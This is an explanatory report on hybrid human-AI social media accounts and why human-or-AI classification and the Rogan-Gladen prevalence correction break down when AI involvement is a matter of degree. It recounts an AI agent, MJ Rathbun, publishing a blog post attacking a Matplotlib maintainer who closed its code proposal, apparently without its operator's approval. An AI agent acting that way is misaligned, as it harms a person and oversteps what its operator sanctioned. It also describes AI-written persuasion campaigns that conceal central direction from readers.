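# Human-AI hybrid accounts and the limits of classifying accounts as human or AI

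## What are hybrid accounts, and what does a prevalence estimate assume about them?

A hybrid account is an online account whose activity comes partly from a person and partly from software or an AI system. Social media researchers have an older term, cyborg account, for one that mixes or alternates human and automated posting. Hybrid accounts make it harder to estimate how much of what appears online is AI, a figure that platforms, researchers and legislators often want. The usual method is to classify every account as human or AI, count the AI accounts, and adjust for classification errors. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, argue that the EU AI Act and Section 230, the American statute that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, both rely on the same kind of division, between humans and bots, to assign liability.

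Three real accounts show how differently people and software can share the work.

Daniel John Sobieski, a Chicago retiree, ran two Twitter accounts that posted more than 1,000 times a day, according to the Daily Herald's *How a Chicago man posts hundreds of pro-Trump tweets each day*, a reprint of an early 2017 Washington Post profile. He wrote the posts himself, and scheduling programs sent them in repeating loops while he ate, slept or talked to his wife. He also spent hours posting by hand, and the schedulers sent several tweets in the time he took to compose one. *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) had already described the general pattern, in which a person registers an account, sets a program to post news feeds while he is away, and returns from time to time to tweet and talk with friends.

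The second account belongs to BeetleB, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The site's *Guidelines* prohibit "generated comments or AI-edited comments". In a thread about that rule, BeetleB told the site's moderator, dang, that a language model often fixes the grammar and spelling in BeetleB's comments. BeetleB still types every comment by hand, pastes nothing from the model, and considers the result entirely their own voice. This is a mild case of AI-assisted posting, in which a person publishes text that an AI system drafted, rewrote or edited.

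In February 2026, an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a change to the Python charting library Matplotlib. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The account belonged to an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. Its operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent or account) later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and claims not to have seen the attack before it was published. MJ Rathbun was a human-supervised agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions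 itself while a person configures it, prompts it, approves its actions or can stop it. The operator supervised it only lightly, and left it running for six days after the attack although they could have shut it down at any time.

### Authorship and control

"Is it AI?" combines at least four questions: who wrote the words, who decided to post them, who set the timing, and who configured the system that did any of this. When a person types into a web page, all four have the same answer, so nobody needs to separate them. For each of the three accounts above, the answers are not all the same.

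| Account | Who wrote the words? | Who decided to post? | Who set the timing? | Who configured the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobieski | Sobieski | Sobieski, when he wrote or queued the post | Sobieski for live posts, the scheduler for queued ones | Sobieski |
| BeetleB | BeetleB, with corrections from a model | BeetleB | BeetleB | BeetleB, by choosing what to ask of the model |
| MJ Rathbun | The agent | The agent, if the operator's statement is true | Timed reminders that the agent created on the operator's instruction | The operator, perhaps with later edits by the agent |

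In this report, a detector is any procedure that flags an account or a text as AI, such as a text classifier or a rule about posting times. A detector based on posting times would flag Sobieski, whose accounts post at all hours, and pass BeetleB. A text classifier might do the reverse. The two would then give opposite results for both people, though neither would have made a mistake.

Kunst and colleagues describe another combination, in which political apps notify thousands of supporters at once, write each a different caption to suit their background, and let them publish it from their own accounts with a couple of taps. One commercial platform, LogiVote, already sells AI-written comments for this purpose. The supporters are real citizens who decide to post, but the app writes the text and chooses the timing. In the paper's words, "identity is authentic, while articulation is synthetic".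 A check for fake identities would correctly pass all of these accounts.

*Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) proposed asking separately how a bot works, what it can do on a platform, and what people use it for. The four questions in the table all concern how the account works. They deliberately leave out purpose and harm, because a wholly automated account can be useful and a wholly human one can be malicious.

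### Where a yes-or-no status breaks down

The question of whether an account is AI may have no correct answer, even when an investigator has complete records of every keystroke, prompt and scheduled job.

Sometimes an account is hard to classify because AI involvement is a matter of degree. The AI share is the fraction of an account's posts, or of a text's words, that an AI system produced. If a language model wrote half of an account's posts, the account's AI share is 0.5. Even when the share is known exactly, labeling the account "AI" or "human" requires a cut-off, and the records do not contain one. Gorwa and Guilbeault raised this problem for cyborg accounts, noting that nobody had established how much automation makes a human user a cyborg, or how much human intervention makes a bot one.

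An account's status can also change over time. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, describes cyborgs as accounts that look like bots in one period and like humans in another. Both classifications can be accurate. The MJ Rathbun blog is a small example, since its operator eventually used it to publish a statement in their own words. The question of who writes such a blog therefore has an answer only for a specified period, such as the day of a particular post.

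Some cases are hard to classify because nobody has fixed the definition. One Hacker News user asked the moderator, dang, whether getting synonyms for a word from an AI counts as AI editing. Dang had already explained that the site deliberately avoids making its rules precise, which is reasonable for a forum but doesn't help someone counting comments. Gorwa and Guilbeault raised similar questions about people who schedule their tweets with ordinary publishing tools, and about organisations like the BBC whose accounts post automatically with occasional human oversight.

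Researchers classify such cases differently. *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015), a study of Twitter, classed accounts with any perceived automation as automated. Chu and colleagues put accounts with evidence of both human and automated activity into a separate cyborg class. An account that mixes personal tweets with a news feed would therefore be automated in the first study and a cyborg in the second. Light editing is also treated inconsistently. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates the prevalence of AI text in scientific preprints, Elazar and Antoniak reason that older grammar and style tools make only small local edits and do not amount to AI generation. But a comment that ChatGPT has lightly corrected for grammar still breaks the Hacker News rule as written.

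This is different from not knowing a definite fact, such as who directed the attack on Shambaugh. He puts 75% on the agent having written and published it without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% on the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% on a human pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous and could have invented their whole statement. A full set of logs would mostly settle the question. Detector error is also uncertainty about a definite fact, and better detectors reduce it, but they cannot supply a missing cut-off, time period or definition.

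### From flagged accounts to prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a given status. The unit of analysis is usually the account, the post or the word, and the choice can greatly change the estimate. Suppose nine of ten accounts belong to people who each post ten times by hand, and the tenth belongs to someone who, like Sobieski, queues 910 posts of his own writing for a scheduler. Then 10% of the accounts and 91% of the posts are automated, but AI wrote none of the words.

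A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to estimate, as distinct from the method and the resulting number. It is easy to confuse one estimand with another. Twitter told investors in 2014 that up to about 8.5% of its active users might have used outside apps for automation. The Daily Herald article cites this figure, adds that independent researchers thought the percentage could be twice as high, and concludes that automated accounts numbered in the tens of millions. But a user who has tried a scheduling app is not the same thing as an automated account, though Sobieski, who typed his own opinions, would fit either description.

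Once a study has an estimand with two classes, it must account for the detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true AI cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of true human cases that it leaves unflagged. Researchers measure both on a calibration set, which contains cases whose origin they know. The human cases often come from old text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses web pages from before 2022 to check for false positives, alongside benchmark texts with known labels, and excludes from calibration any benchmark that overlaps with a detector's training data. Many studies do not account for detector errors. The same paper lists two other 2026 studies of the web, by Dolezal and colleagues and by the Pew Research Center, as correcting for neither false positives nor false negatives.

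The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from a simple accounting identity. Flagged cases are either AI cases that the detector caught or human cases that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

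Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flagged share = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the false-alarm rate, 1 − specificity, and dividing by the bracket then yields the Rogan-Gladen correction:

**prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a detector with sensitivity 0.92 and specificity 0.98 examines 1,000 accounts and flags 164. The corrected prevalence is (0.164 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.144 / 0.90 = 16%. As a check, if 160 of the accounts are AI and 840 are human, the detector flags an average of 147.2 AI accounts and 16.8 human accounts, for a total of 164.

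The correction lowered the estimate only slightly here, from 16.4% to 16%, because the 12.8 AI accounts that the detector missed nearly offset the 16.8 people it wrongly flagged. When AI accounts are rare, these errors no longer offset each other. If the same detector flags 38 accounts in 1,000, the corrected prevalence is 2%, and slightly more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people. If it flags 15, the formula returns a negative number. Edwards and colleagues treat an estimate below 0 or above 1 as a sign that the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed share. The formula also fails when sensitivity and specificity sum to 1, because the detector then flags AI and human accounts at the same rate and its output gives no information about prevalence.

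Uncertainty about the error rates makes the corrected estimate less certain. With exact error rates, the 16% in the example has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If researchers had estimated the rates from 200 AI and 200 human accounts, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. Smaller calibration sets can add much more uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women and girls, 12 of whom tested positive. The correction lowers the prevalence estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Under their variance formula, about four fifths of that variance comes from measuring specificity on only 32 uninfected people.

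Even with a large calibration set, the correction needs error rates that carry over to the population under study, which Edwards and colleagues call transportable. Elazar and Antoniak's results show that error rates can easily fail to carry over. One of their two methods, Alpha, estimates the AI-written fraction of a whole collection from its adjectives. On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT had spread, it attributed 13.1% of review papers to AI but only 1.9% of other papers. They corrected each group with its own rate. If they had applied the 1.9% rate to review papers, the formula would have given a prevalence of about 11%, even with perfect sensitivity, when the true figure was close to zero.

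Sensitivity is harder to carry over, because confirmed examples of recent AI use are scarce and the obvious ones are the easiest to collect. BeetleB argued to dang that careful use of a language model goes unnoticed by design, so the comments everyone recognises as AI may be a small minority. If the detector in the worked example caught 92% of blatant cases but only 60% of the AI accounts on the platform, 164 flags would correspond to a prevalence of nearly 25%, and the reported 16% would be far too low.

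The other assumption, that two true classes exist, is built into the definitions of the error rates. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines sensitivity and specificity for samples whose disease status is "known with certainty", which is generally possible for an infection. An account with an AI share of 0.4 belongs to neither class, so a detector's result for it counts towards neither rate, and the correction has no term for it. Chu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by hand-labelling 2,000 humans, 2,000 bots and 2,000 cyborgs, but they discarded accounts they found too uncertain to classify. A study with only two classes has to force the cyborgs into one of them or leave them out of the calibration set, and they remain in the population either way.

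## How have cyborg accounts been defined and counted?

Researchers have counted cyborg accounts in two main ways. Chu and colleagues read an account's posting history as a whole and classified the account as human, bot or cyborg. Ng, Robertson and Carley (2024), in *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media*, looked for accounts that a detector labels as a bot on some days and as a human on others. Both teams studied Twitter before language models were in wide use there, and their estimates range from about 16% to 38% of accounts. Much of that spread comes from how each team defined a cyborg.

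### Three classes instead of two

Chu and colleagues define a cyborg as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". They first published their study in 2010, as *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, and published an extended version in 2012, for which they collected 512,407 accounts in one month. They found about 84% of these accounts by starting from five random users and working outwards through follower lists, and the rest by recording who had written the newest public tweets.

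To train a classifier, the researchers labelled accounts by hand, usually reading 60 or more tweets from each. Original and specific remarks, such as a complaint about last night's baseball game, counted as evidence of a human. Automatic news feeds, duplicate tweets, spam links and mass following counted as evidence of a bot. An account with evidence of both was labelled a cyborg. Many of the cyborgs belonged to companies and websites whose staff answered customers between automatic posts.

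The classifier has four parts. The first measures how regular an account's timing is. It sorts the gaps between successive tweets into bins by length, then computes how uncertain the next gap remains once the previous ones are known:

H(next gap | previous gaps) = H(previous gaps and next gap together) − H(previous gaps)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Low entropy suggests automation and high entropy suggests a person. A program that posts exactly once an hour scores zero, because the gaps between its posts are fully predictable. But in a short record, a long run of gaps that occurs only once also looks perfectly predictable. Chu and colleagues therefore add a correction that grows with the share of runs that occur only once, and take the lowest result across different run lengths.

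The second part, a spam filter, compares pairs of words in the tweets with known spam. The third part collects account properties. The most useful were the share of tweets containing links (97% for bots on average, 29% for humans) and the tools that sent the tweets, since people mostly used the website or a phone and bots mostly used automated programs. The fourth part combines this evidence in a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the class. The system classified 82.8% of the labelled accounts correctly using timing alone, and 96.0% using all the evidence.

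The table shows how each version of the classifier sorted the labelled accounts in each class. The first figure in each cell is from the 2010 version, which used a simpler linear scoring rule for the last step, and the second is from the 2012 version.

| True class | Classified as human | Classified as cyborg | Classified as bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.9% / 98.6% | 5.1% / 1.4% | 0 / negligible |
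| Cyborg | 9.8% / 3.3% | 82.8% / 91.6% | 7.4% / 5.1% |
| Bot | 0 / negligible | 6.3% / 2.3% | 93.7% / 97.7% |

Almost every error involves the cyborg class. In 2010 the classifier mislabeled 286 of 3,000 test accounts, and every mistake either put a cyborg in another class or labeled another account a cyborg. Chu and colleagues found that the owners of cyborgs mistaken for humans often replied to followers by hand, which made the timing less regular. The classification therefore depended on how much the owner took part, although the definition requires only that both a person and a program take part.

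The 2010 classifier classified 48.7% of accounts in the whole collection as humans, 37.5% as cyborgs and 13.8% as bots. The 2012 classifier gave 53.2%, 36.2% and 10.5%, on what appears to be the same crawl. The Rogan-Gladen correction can be extended to three classes, with one equation for each observed share. Solving these equations with the error rates in the table raises the cyborg share to about 41.5% for 2010 and 38.5% for 2012.

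These corrections are small compared with the effect of returning to two classes, human and bot. Chu and colleagues note that cyborgs could be treated as bots under a strict policy or as humans under a loose one. With the 2012 figures, 46.7% of Twitter accounts count as automated under the strict policy and 10.5% under the loose one, a gap that a better classifier would not narrow.

The error rates measured on the labelled accounts may also not hold for the rest. The 6,000 labelled accounts had posted 8.35 million tweets, or about 1,400 each, while the full collection contained 42 million tweets, or about 82 per account. Chu and colleagues did not compute timing entropy for accounts with 100 tweets or fewer, so their best single feature was missing for at least 18% of the collection and probably for far more. They also discarded accounts they were too uncertain to label, which probably included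 many of the cyborgs that are hardest to classify.

### Where does a cyborg begin?

The missing cut-off that Gorwa and Guilbeault pointed out means that the same tool can count as evidence for different classes in different studies. One of their examples is TweetDeck, which Twitter bought in 2011 and which lets users schedule tweets and manage several accounts. Chu and colleagues list it among the tools of human users, reasoning that posting through it generally requires a person. Ng and colleagues cite earlier work that treats its use as a sign of a cyborg.

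Newsroom feeds, such as those of the BBC, raise the opposite problem. If an editor watches an automatic feed but never needs to step in, the tweets show no sign of the editor, and someone labelling the account would call it a bot. If the editor writes one tweet apologising for a wrong headline, the account shows both human and automated activity and would be labelled a cyborg, though the supervision has not changed.

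Chu and colleagues arguably do set a boundary, since any mix of human and automated activity makes an account a cyborg, but this rule is hard to apply to a sample of tweets. If one in a hundred of an account's tweets is automated, a random sample of 60 will contain none of them about 55% of the time. In practice, the labellers could therefore identify a cyborg only if they noticed the mixing, which depended on how many tweets they read.

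Gorwa and Guilbeault also describe people who volunteered their own profiles during the 2017 British general election, letting a program post political content from them part of the time. They also discuss poorly paid "clickworkers" who like and share content by hand. These workers may use no automation, but they do work that people usually associate with bots.

Software and people can also divide the work of running an account without taking turns. For *Social Bots* (2017), Grimme, Preuss and colleagues built 30 such accounts with the German television station Pro7. Software selected whom to follow, timed the posts, and gave each account its own day and night cycle, while people wrote the posts. The accounts gained about 1,350 followers in eight days, and many of those followers were surprised or angry when the team revealed the experiment. BotOrNot, a detector that scores accounts from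 0 to 1, gave the accounts scores near the middle.

Grimme and colleagues call these accounts hybrid social bots, because their definition of a social bot includes agents that people partly steer. Chu and colleagues could have labelled the same accounts human because the text was original, or cyborg if they had noticed the automation. A definition based on alternation between a person and software would probably exclude them, since both contribute to the same posts.

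### Counting changes of label

Ng and colleagues tried to replace these judgements with a repeatable rule. They define a cyborg as an account that a detector classifies as a bot in one time window and as a human in another, with a large difference between the two scores. Applying the rule requires only an ordinary bot detector and posts spread over a long enough period, with no need for hand-labelled cyborgs.

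They collected English-language tweets about the coronavirus pandemic and the 2020 American elections, in six separate months for each topic between April 2020 and May 2021. They kept only the accounts that appeared in every month of collection, which reduced the pandemic dataset from 62 million accounts to about 2.25 million and the election dataset from 24 million to about 0.93 million. They give the total as 3.1 million. Fewer than 4% of the original accounts remained in either dataset, so the results describe persistent posters on two heavily debated subjects.

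Ng and colleagues grouped each account's tweets by day and scored each day with BotHunter, a detector that uses account details and posting times. They labeled an account a bot on days when it scored 0.70 or more and a human on days when it scored lower. A flip is a change of label from one day to the next. They counted an account as a cyborg if it flipped at least three times and its score changed by at least 0.10 on average when it flipped. They set both limits near the 75th percentile of the values they observed.

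This rule classifies 15.85% of the accounts in the coronavirus dataset and 21.36% of those in the election dataset as cyborgs. Ng and colleagues sometimes give the limit as "at least" three flips and sometimes as "more than" three, which changes the share of cyborgs considerably. The shares below are calculated from their published distribution of flips, before any condition on scores is applied.

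| Number of flips required | Coronavirus dataset | Election dataset |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 24.2% | 30.0% |
| More than 3 | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| More than 4 | 9.4% | 13.8% |

The reported cyborg shares match the middle row almost exactly, which suggests that the condition on score differences excluded hardly any accounts. The period is also unclear, because Ng and colleagues say in one place that the flips occurred within a month and in another that they occurred over a year-long collection.

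Two authors checked a sample of the selected accounts by hand and agreed that they were cyborgs. A year later, they sorted a sample of 4,457 accounts by type and found that 36% were activists, 27% were well-known people such as politicians, and 12% were others. Twitter had suspended the remaining 25%. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance), but this figure measures agreement on the type of account, not on whether an account is a cyborg. Checking only accounts that the rule selected also cannot show how many cyborgs it missed.

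One account labelled a cyborg belonged to a British politician who retweeted information about vaccination centres and local services on some days and wrote about personal events on others. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a social media manager may have sent the bot-like retweets by hand. An account can therefore count as a cyborg even if no software ever posted for it. The rule identifies accounts that BotHunter classifies differently on different days, which is weaker evidence than a record of who or what was posting.

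### Can detector noise produce the same flips?

A detector's output varies from day to day even when nothing about the operator changes. Suppose that a detector flags an account with the same probability q every day, independently of the day before. The label flips if the detector flags the account and then does not, which has probability q(1 − q), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. For each pair of successive days, then:

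**expected number of flips = 2q(1 − q)**

At q = 0.5, this is half a flip per pair of consecutive days. Ten days contain nine such pairs, so the account flips 4.5 times on average. It has about a 75% chance of flipping more than three times, even if the same person wrote every tweet.

Over a longer period, a less ambiguous account can also exceed the limit. With q = 0.1, a human account that posts every day for 30 days flips 5.2 times on average. Two separate misclassified days are enough, since each causes a flip to "bot" and another back to "human".

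Daily windows make such errors likely because they contain so few tweets. Even if the 2.25 million accounts in the coronavirus dataset had written every tweet collected on the subject, they would have averaged 158 tweets each over six months, or less than one a day. Chu and colleagues warned that automation is nearly impossible to detect from a very small number of tweets. But BotHunter also uses account details that change little from day to day, which should keep many accounts' labels stable, and between 70% and 76% of accounts did flip no more than twice.

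Ng and colleagues give three reasons not to worry about false positives. First, they exclude accounts with only one or two flips, but this protects an account only against a single isolated error, as the example of two bad days shows. Second, the number of accounts falls quickly as the number of flips rises. Noise would produce the same pattern if most accounts had a q close to 0 or 1 and a minority fell in between. Third, they expect false classifications to balance out in such a large dataset. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, but they all add to a count of flips, so a larger dataset makes the inflated count more precise without correcting it.

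They find further support in the nearly even split between the two directions of change. In the coronavirus data, cyborgs changed from bot to human 3.59 times on average and from human to bot 3.61 times. But in any unbroken sequence of bot and human labels, the two counts can differ by at most one, because an account has to change back before it can make the same change again, so noise alone would produce the same balance.

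The condition on score differences only partly separates real changes from noise. It removes accounts whose scores barely cross the line, such as from 0.69 to 0.71, but a change from 0.65 to 0.75 satisfies it, even though neither score is clear evidence of a human or a bot. If an account's daily scores are normally distributed around 0.70 with standard deviation s, the average difference at a flip is about 1.6 × s, so a standard deviation of just over 0.06 is enough to meet the 0.10 limit. The condition therefore removes accounts with steady scores near the boundary and keeps those with erratic scores, whether the scores vary because the operator changed or because there were too few tweets.

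An account that really alternates between human and automated control can show fewer flips than random detector error would produce. If a scheduler runs an account for five days and its owner then runs it for five, a perfect detector records one flip, and Ng and colleagues would not count the account as a cyborg. A detector that labels each of those ten days by coin toss records 4.5 flips on average. The rule works best for an operator who switches every day or two, which is also the pattern that random error most resembles.

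A direct test would be to split each day's tweets at random into two halves and score both, so that each half comes from the same operator or mixture of operators. If the two halves receive different labels about as often as successive days do, most of the label changes are noise. If the halves nearly always agree while successive days differ, something about the account is changing. Until such a test supports a stronger reading, it is safer to read 15.85% and 21.36% as the shares of persistent accounts with unstable BotHunter labels. Comparing these figures with the 36% reported by Chu and colleagues also doesn't show that cyborgs became rarer, because the two studies counted different things in different populations.

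### Accounts that mix people and language models

The features that worked in 2012 were suited to an older kind of automation. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts bots that followed fixed scripts with newer ones that use language models to write personalised, human-like text suited to the context. Chu and colleagues had considered the share of links especially hard for bots to evade, because a 140-character tweet left little room for a message without one. An account made to argue about a tax bill doesn't need links, and a language model can give it a new argument each time. When Chu and colleagues removed links and posting tools from their classifier, accuracy fell to 88.9% even on their own data.

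Kunst and colleagues call the app-run campaigns described earlier "cyborg propaganda", which they define by the central hub that supplies the messages, not by the accounts that publish them. They distinguish this from the alternating accounts of Ng and colleagues, since a campaign's supporters need not automate anything and may use their accounts normally. The hub hides the central direction behind the posts from readers, and they therefore treat the hub as the unit to regulate. Their argument is conceptual, but the services exist. Investigative reporters have confirmed clients of LogiVote in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, and leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content for them.

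Neither older method is suited to finding these supporters. They post from ordinary phones at times when people are awake, and their messages are not copies of each other, so a classifier like that of Chu and colleagues would probably label them human. Their labels may not flip either, because a supporter can write some posts and take others from the app on the same day. A measure of coordination across many accounts is more likely to detect the campaign, but it would not show which words each supporter wrote.

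Some newer detectors look for changes in the writing itself. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), another survey, describes StyloCPA, a method that uses language models to follow a user's style over time and find sudden changes. The survey describes this approach as critical for detecting accounts that alternate between human and AI operation. Looking for a lasting shift avoids part of the problem with counting flips, since one odd day need not count as a change. But an abrupt change of style can also mean that the owner sold the account to another person or began using a model to correct their grammar, as BeetleB does. An account that has mixed its owner's words with a model's in every post may show no change at all.

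## Why does the standard correction fail when AI involvement is a matter of degree?

The Rogan-Gladen correction has no term for hybrid accounts, but it still returns a percentage when some of the accounts are hybrids. That percentage is a weighted count in which each fully AI account counts as one, each human account counts as zero, and each hybrid counts as a fraction that depends on how often the detector flags accounts like it. Two detectors with the same measured error rates can therefore give very different estimates for the same platform. Both estimates can also rise while the number of fully AI accounts stays the same.

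The derivation below is original, and uses only the Rogan-Gladen formula and one new definition.

### Error rates depend on the mix of accounts

A detector's response curve, g(a), is the probability that it flags an account whose AI share is a. If g(0.5) = 0.80, the detector flags 80% of accounts where AI wrote half the posts. g(0) is the false-alarm rate for fully human accounts, and g(1) is the detection rate for fully AI accounts.

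To sort accounts into two classes, researchers have to choose a threshold c and call an account AI if its AI share, A, is at least c. The two error rates then follow from the response curve:

sensitivity = average of g(A) over accounts with A ≥ c

specificity = 1 − average of g(A) over accounts with A < c

These averages depend on which accounts the population contains, so they can change even if the detector does not. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts. People wrote every post on 600 of them (A = 0), AI wrote half the posts on 300 (A = 0.5), and AI wrote every post on the remaining 100 (A = 1). A detector flags 2% of the human accounts, 80% of the hybrids and 92% of the fully AI accounts, for a total of 12 + 240 + 92 = 344. The detector's sensitivity and specificity depend on what counts as an AI account.

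| Definition of an AI account | True prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system wrote at least some posts | 40% | 83% | 98% |
| An AI system wrote every post | 10% | 92% | 72% |

Now suppose that 150 of the human account owners start letting an AI system write half of their posts. The detector flags 461 accounts instead of 344. Under the stricter definition, its specificity falls from 72% to 59%, because more of the accounts outside the AI class are hybrids, which it tends to flag. Researchers who kept using the 72% measured before the change would estimate that 28% of accounts are fully AI, when the true figure is still 10%.

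### What the corrected figure measures

Those researchers at least had hybrids in their calibration set. A calibration set made of old human text and newly generated AI text measures only g(0) and g(1). The flagged share, however, is the average of g(A) over the whole population, written E[g(A)]. Putting these quantities into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives:

corrected figure = (E[g(A)] − g(0)) / (g(1) − g(0))

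Since g(0) and g(1) are constants, they can move inside the average:

**corrected figure = E[h(A)], where h(a) = (g(a) − g(0)) / (g(1) − g(0))**

The function h gives each account's weight in the count. It equals 0 for a human account and 1 for a fully AI account. For a hybrid, it depends on a part of the response curve that the calibration set does not cover.

The table compares the detector above (the broad detector) with a narrow detector that flags only 20% of hybrids. Both flag 2% of human accounts and 92% of fully AI accounts, so testing them on a calibration set without hybrids would not reveal the difference.

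| | Broad detector | Narrow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hybrids flagged | 80% | 20% |
| Weight of each hybrid, h(0.5) | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Accounts flagged | 344 | 164 |
| Corrected figure | 36% | 16% |
| Accounts flagged after 150 people start using AI | 461 | 191 |
| Corrected figure after the change | 49% | 19% |

Before the change, 10% of accounts are fully AI, 40% contain some AI writing, and the mean AI share is 25%. After the change, 10% are still fully AI, but 55% contain some AI writing and the mean AI share is 32.5%. Neither detector's corrected figure matches any of these quantities, before or after the change.

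The narrow detector's results match those in the earlier worked example, where the true prevalence was 16%, but here no threshold gives a prevalence of 16%.

The corrected figure has a simple meaning for some response curves. If g is a straight line, h(a) = a, and the corrected figure is the mean AI share. If g jumps from g(0) to g(1) at some AI share c, the corrected figure is the prevalence at that threshold.

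A study can produce either kind of curve, depending on how it turns post classifications into account classifications. Suppose a text classifier flags 2% of human posts and 92% of AI posts, its errors are independent from post to post, and the study draws posts at random from each account's long history. The table shows the results of applying three possible rules to the original 1,000 accounts.

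| An account counts as flagged if the classifier flags... | Human accounts flagged | Hybrids flagged | Fully AI accounts flagged | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only post drawn | 2% | 47% | 92% | 25% |
| at least one of ten posts | 18% | 99.8% | almost 100% | 40% |
| all ten posts | almost 0% | 0.05% | 43% | 10% |

When a study checks one post per account, the correction recovers the mean AI share exactly. When it checks ten posts and requires at least one flag, the result is almost exactly the share of accounts with any AI writing. Requiring all ten to be flagged gives the share of accounts that are fully AI. All three studies use the same classifier and could describe their result as the percentage of AI accounts.

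### Bounds on the fully AI share

When the response to hybrids is unknown, the corrected figure can still provide bounds. If the detector flags hybrids at least as often as human accounts and at most as often as fully AI accounts, every h(a) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible result comes from giving every hybrid a weight of 0, and the highest from giving every hybrid a weight of 1. Therefore:

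**fully AI share ≤ corrected figure ≤ share of accounts with any AI writing**

An estimate of 36% then implies that, apart from sampling error, at most 36% of accounts are fully AI and at least 36% contain some AI writing. It gives no such bound on the mean AI share. In the example, the mean is 25%, and the broad detector's estimate is above it while the narrow detector's is below.

The bounds fail if a detector flags hybrids more often than fully AI accounts. A detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style could do this, because an account run entirely by one model may write very consistently. Suppose such a detector flags 2% of human accounts, 80% of hybrids and 30% of fully AI accounts. The corrected figure is 94%, although only 40% of the accounts contain any AI writing. Since 94% is a possible prevalence, a reader can't tell from the figure alone that it is wrong.

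A change in the population can also stop the style detector from qualifying as a test. As Edwards and colleagues explain, Rogan and Gladen call a process a test only if it detects the condition better than chance. If "AI" means fully AI, the detector flags 30% of AI accounts and 28% of the others, so it barely qualifies. After 150 human accounts become hybrids, it flags 41% of the others and no longer qualifies. Edwards and colleagues note that the correction still works for a process that performs worse than chance, but only with the right error rates. The variance of the estimate can also become very large when the two flagging rates are nearly equal.

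The response curve g is an average over different kinds of account. One account with an AI share of 0.5 might alternate between posts by its owner and posts by a model, while another might mix sentences by both in every post. A detector may respond differently to these accounts, so g(0.5) measured on one kind of hybrid may not hold for the other.

The calibration in Elazar and Antoniak's study also provides no information about mixed papers. For their Alpha method, they took the false-positive rate from papers written before ChatGPT spread and assumed that the false-negative rate was zero or negligible. Alpha does not label individual papers, so the derivation applies to it only by analogy. Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge that current detectors cannot distinguish papers that a model wrote from papers that it helped to write.

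Their own data suggest that many papers fall in between. They ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on the full text of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had already flagged, and it flagged only 58% of them. Some authors probably used a model for the abstract and wrote most of the paper themselves, although Pangram may also respond differently to long documents.

### Spectrum effects in medicine

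Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI detectors existed. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen wrote that screening tests "purport to separate people with disease from people without", which assumes two groups. The same year, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* that a test can look more accurate than it is if researchers evaluate it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They argued that a broader range might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment about two tests then in use, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood substance associated with some cancers.

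*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses simulations to show how this happens. Each simulated person had a true value of some continuous trait, such as blood glucose, and had the disease if that value was above a threshold. The test measured the trait with some error, so it misclassified people near the threshold more often than people far from it. In two simulated populations, 20% of people had the disease. When the trait followed a single bell-shaped distribution, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the population formed two well-separated groups, the same test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%.

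Researchers can end up with separated groups when they recruit cases from a hospital and controls from the community. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a chapter from a University of California, San Francisco course, warns that studies which sample cases and non-cases separately tend to select people whose status is unusually clear. Researchers who collect human text from before ChatGPT and prompt a model for AI text use a similar design.

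In the simulation, this would hardly affect a prevalence estimate. The test with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity gives a positive result for 21% of people. Correcting that figure with the wrong rates, 98% and 99%, gives 20.6%, close to the true 20%. The missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel because the test uses the same threshold as the definition of the disease. An AI detector's effective threshold may be far from the one in a study's definition, so its errors may not cancel. When the broad detector is used to find fully AI accounts, it misses 8 of them and wrongly flags 252 others.

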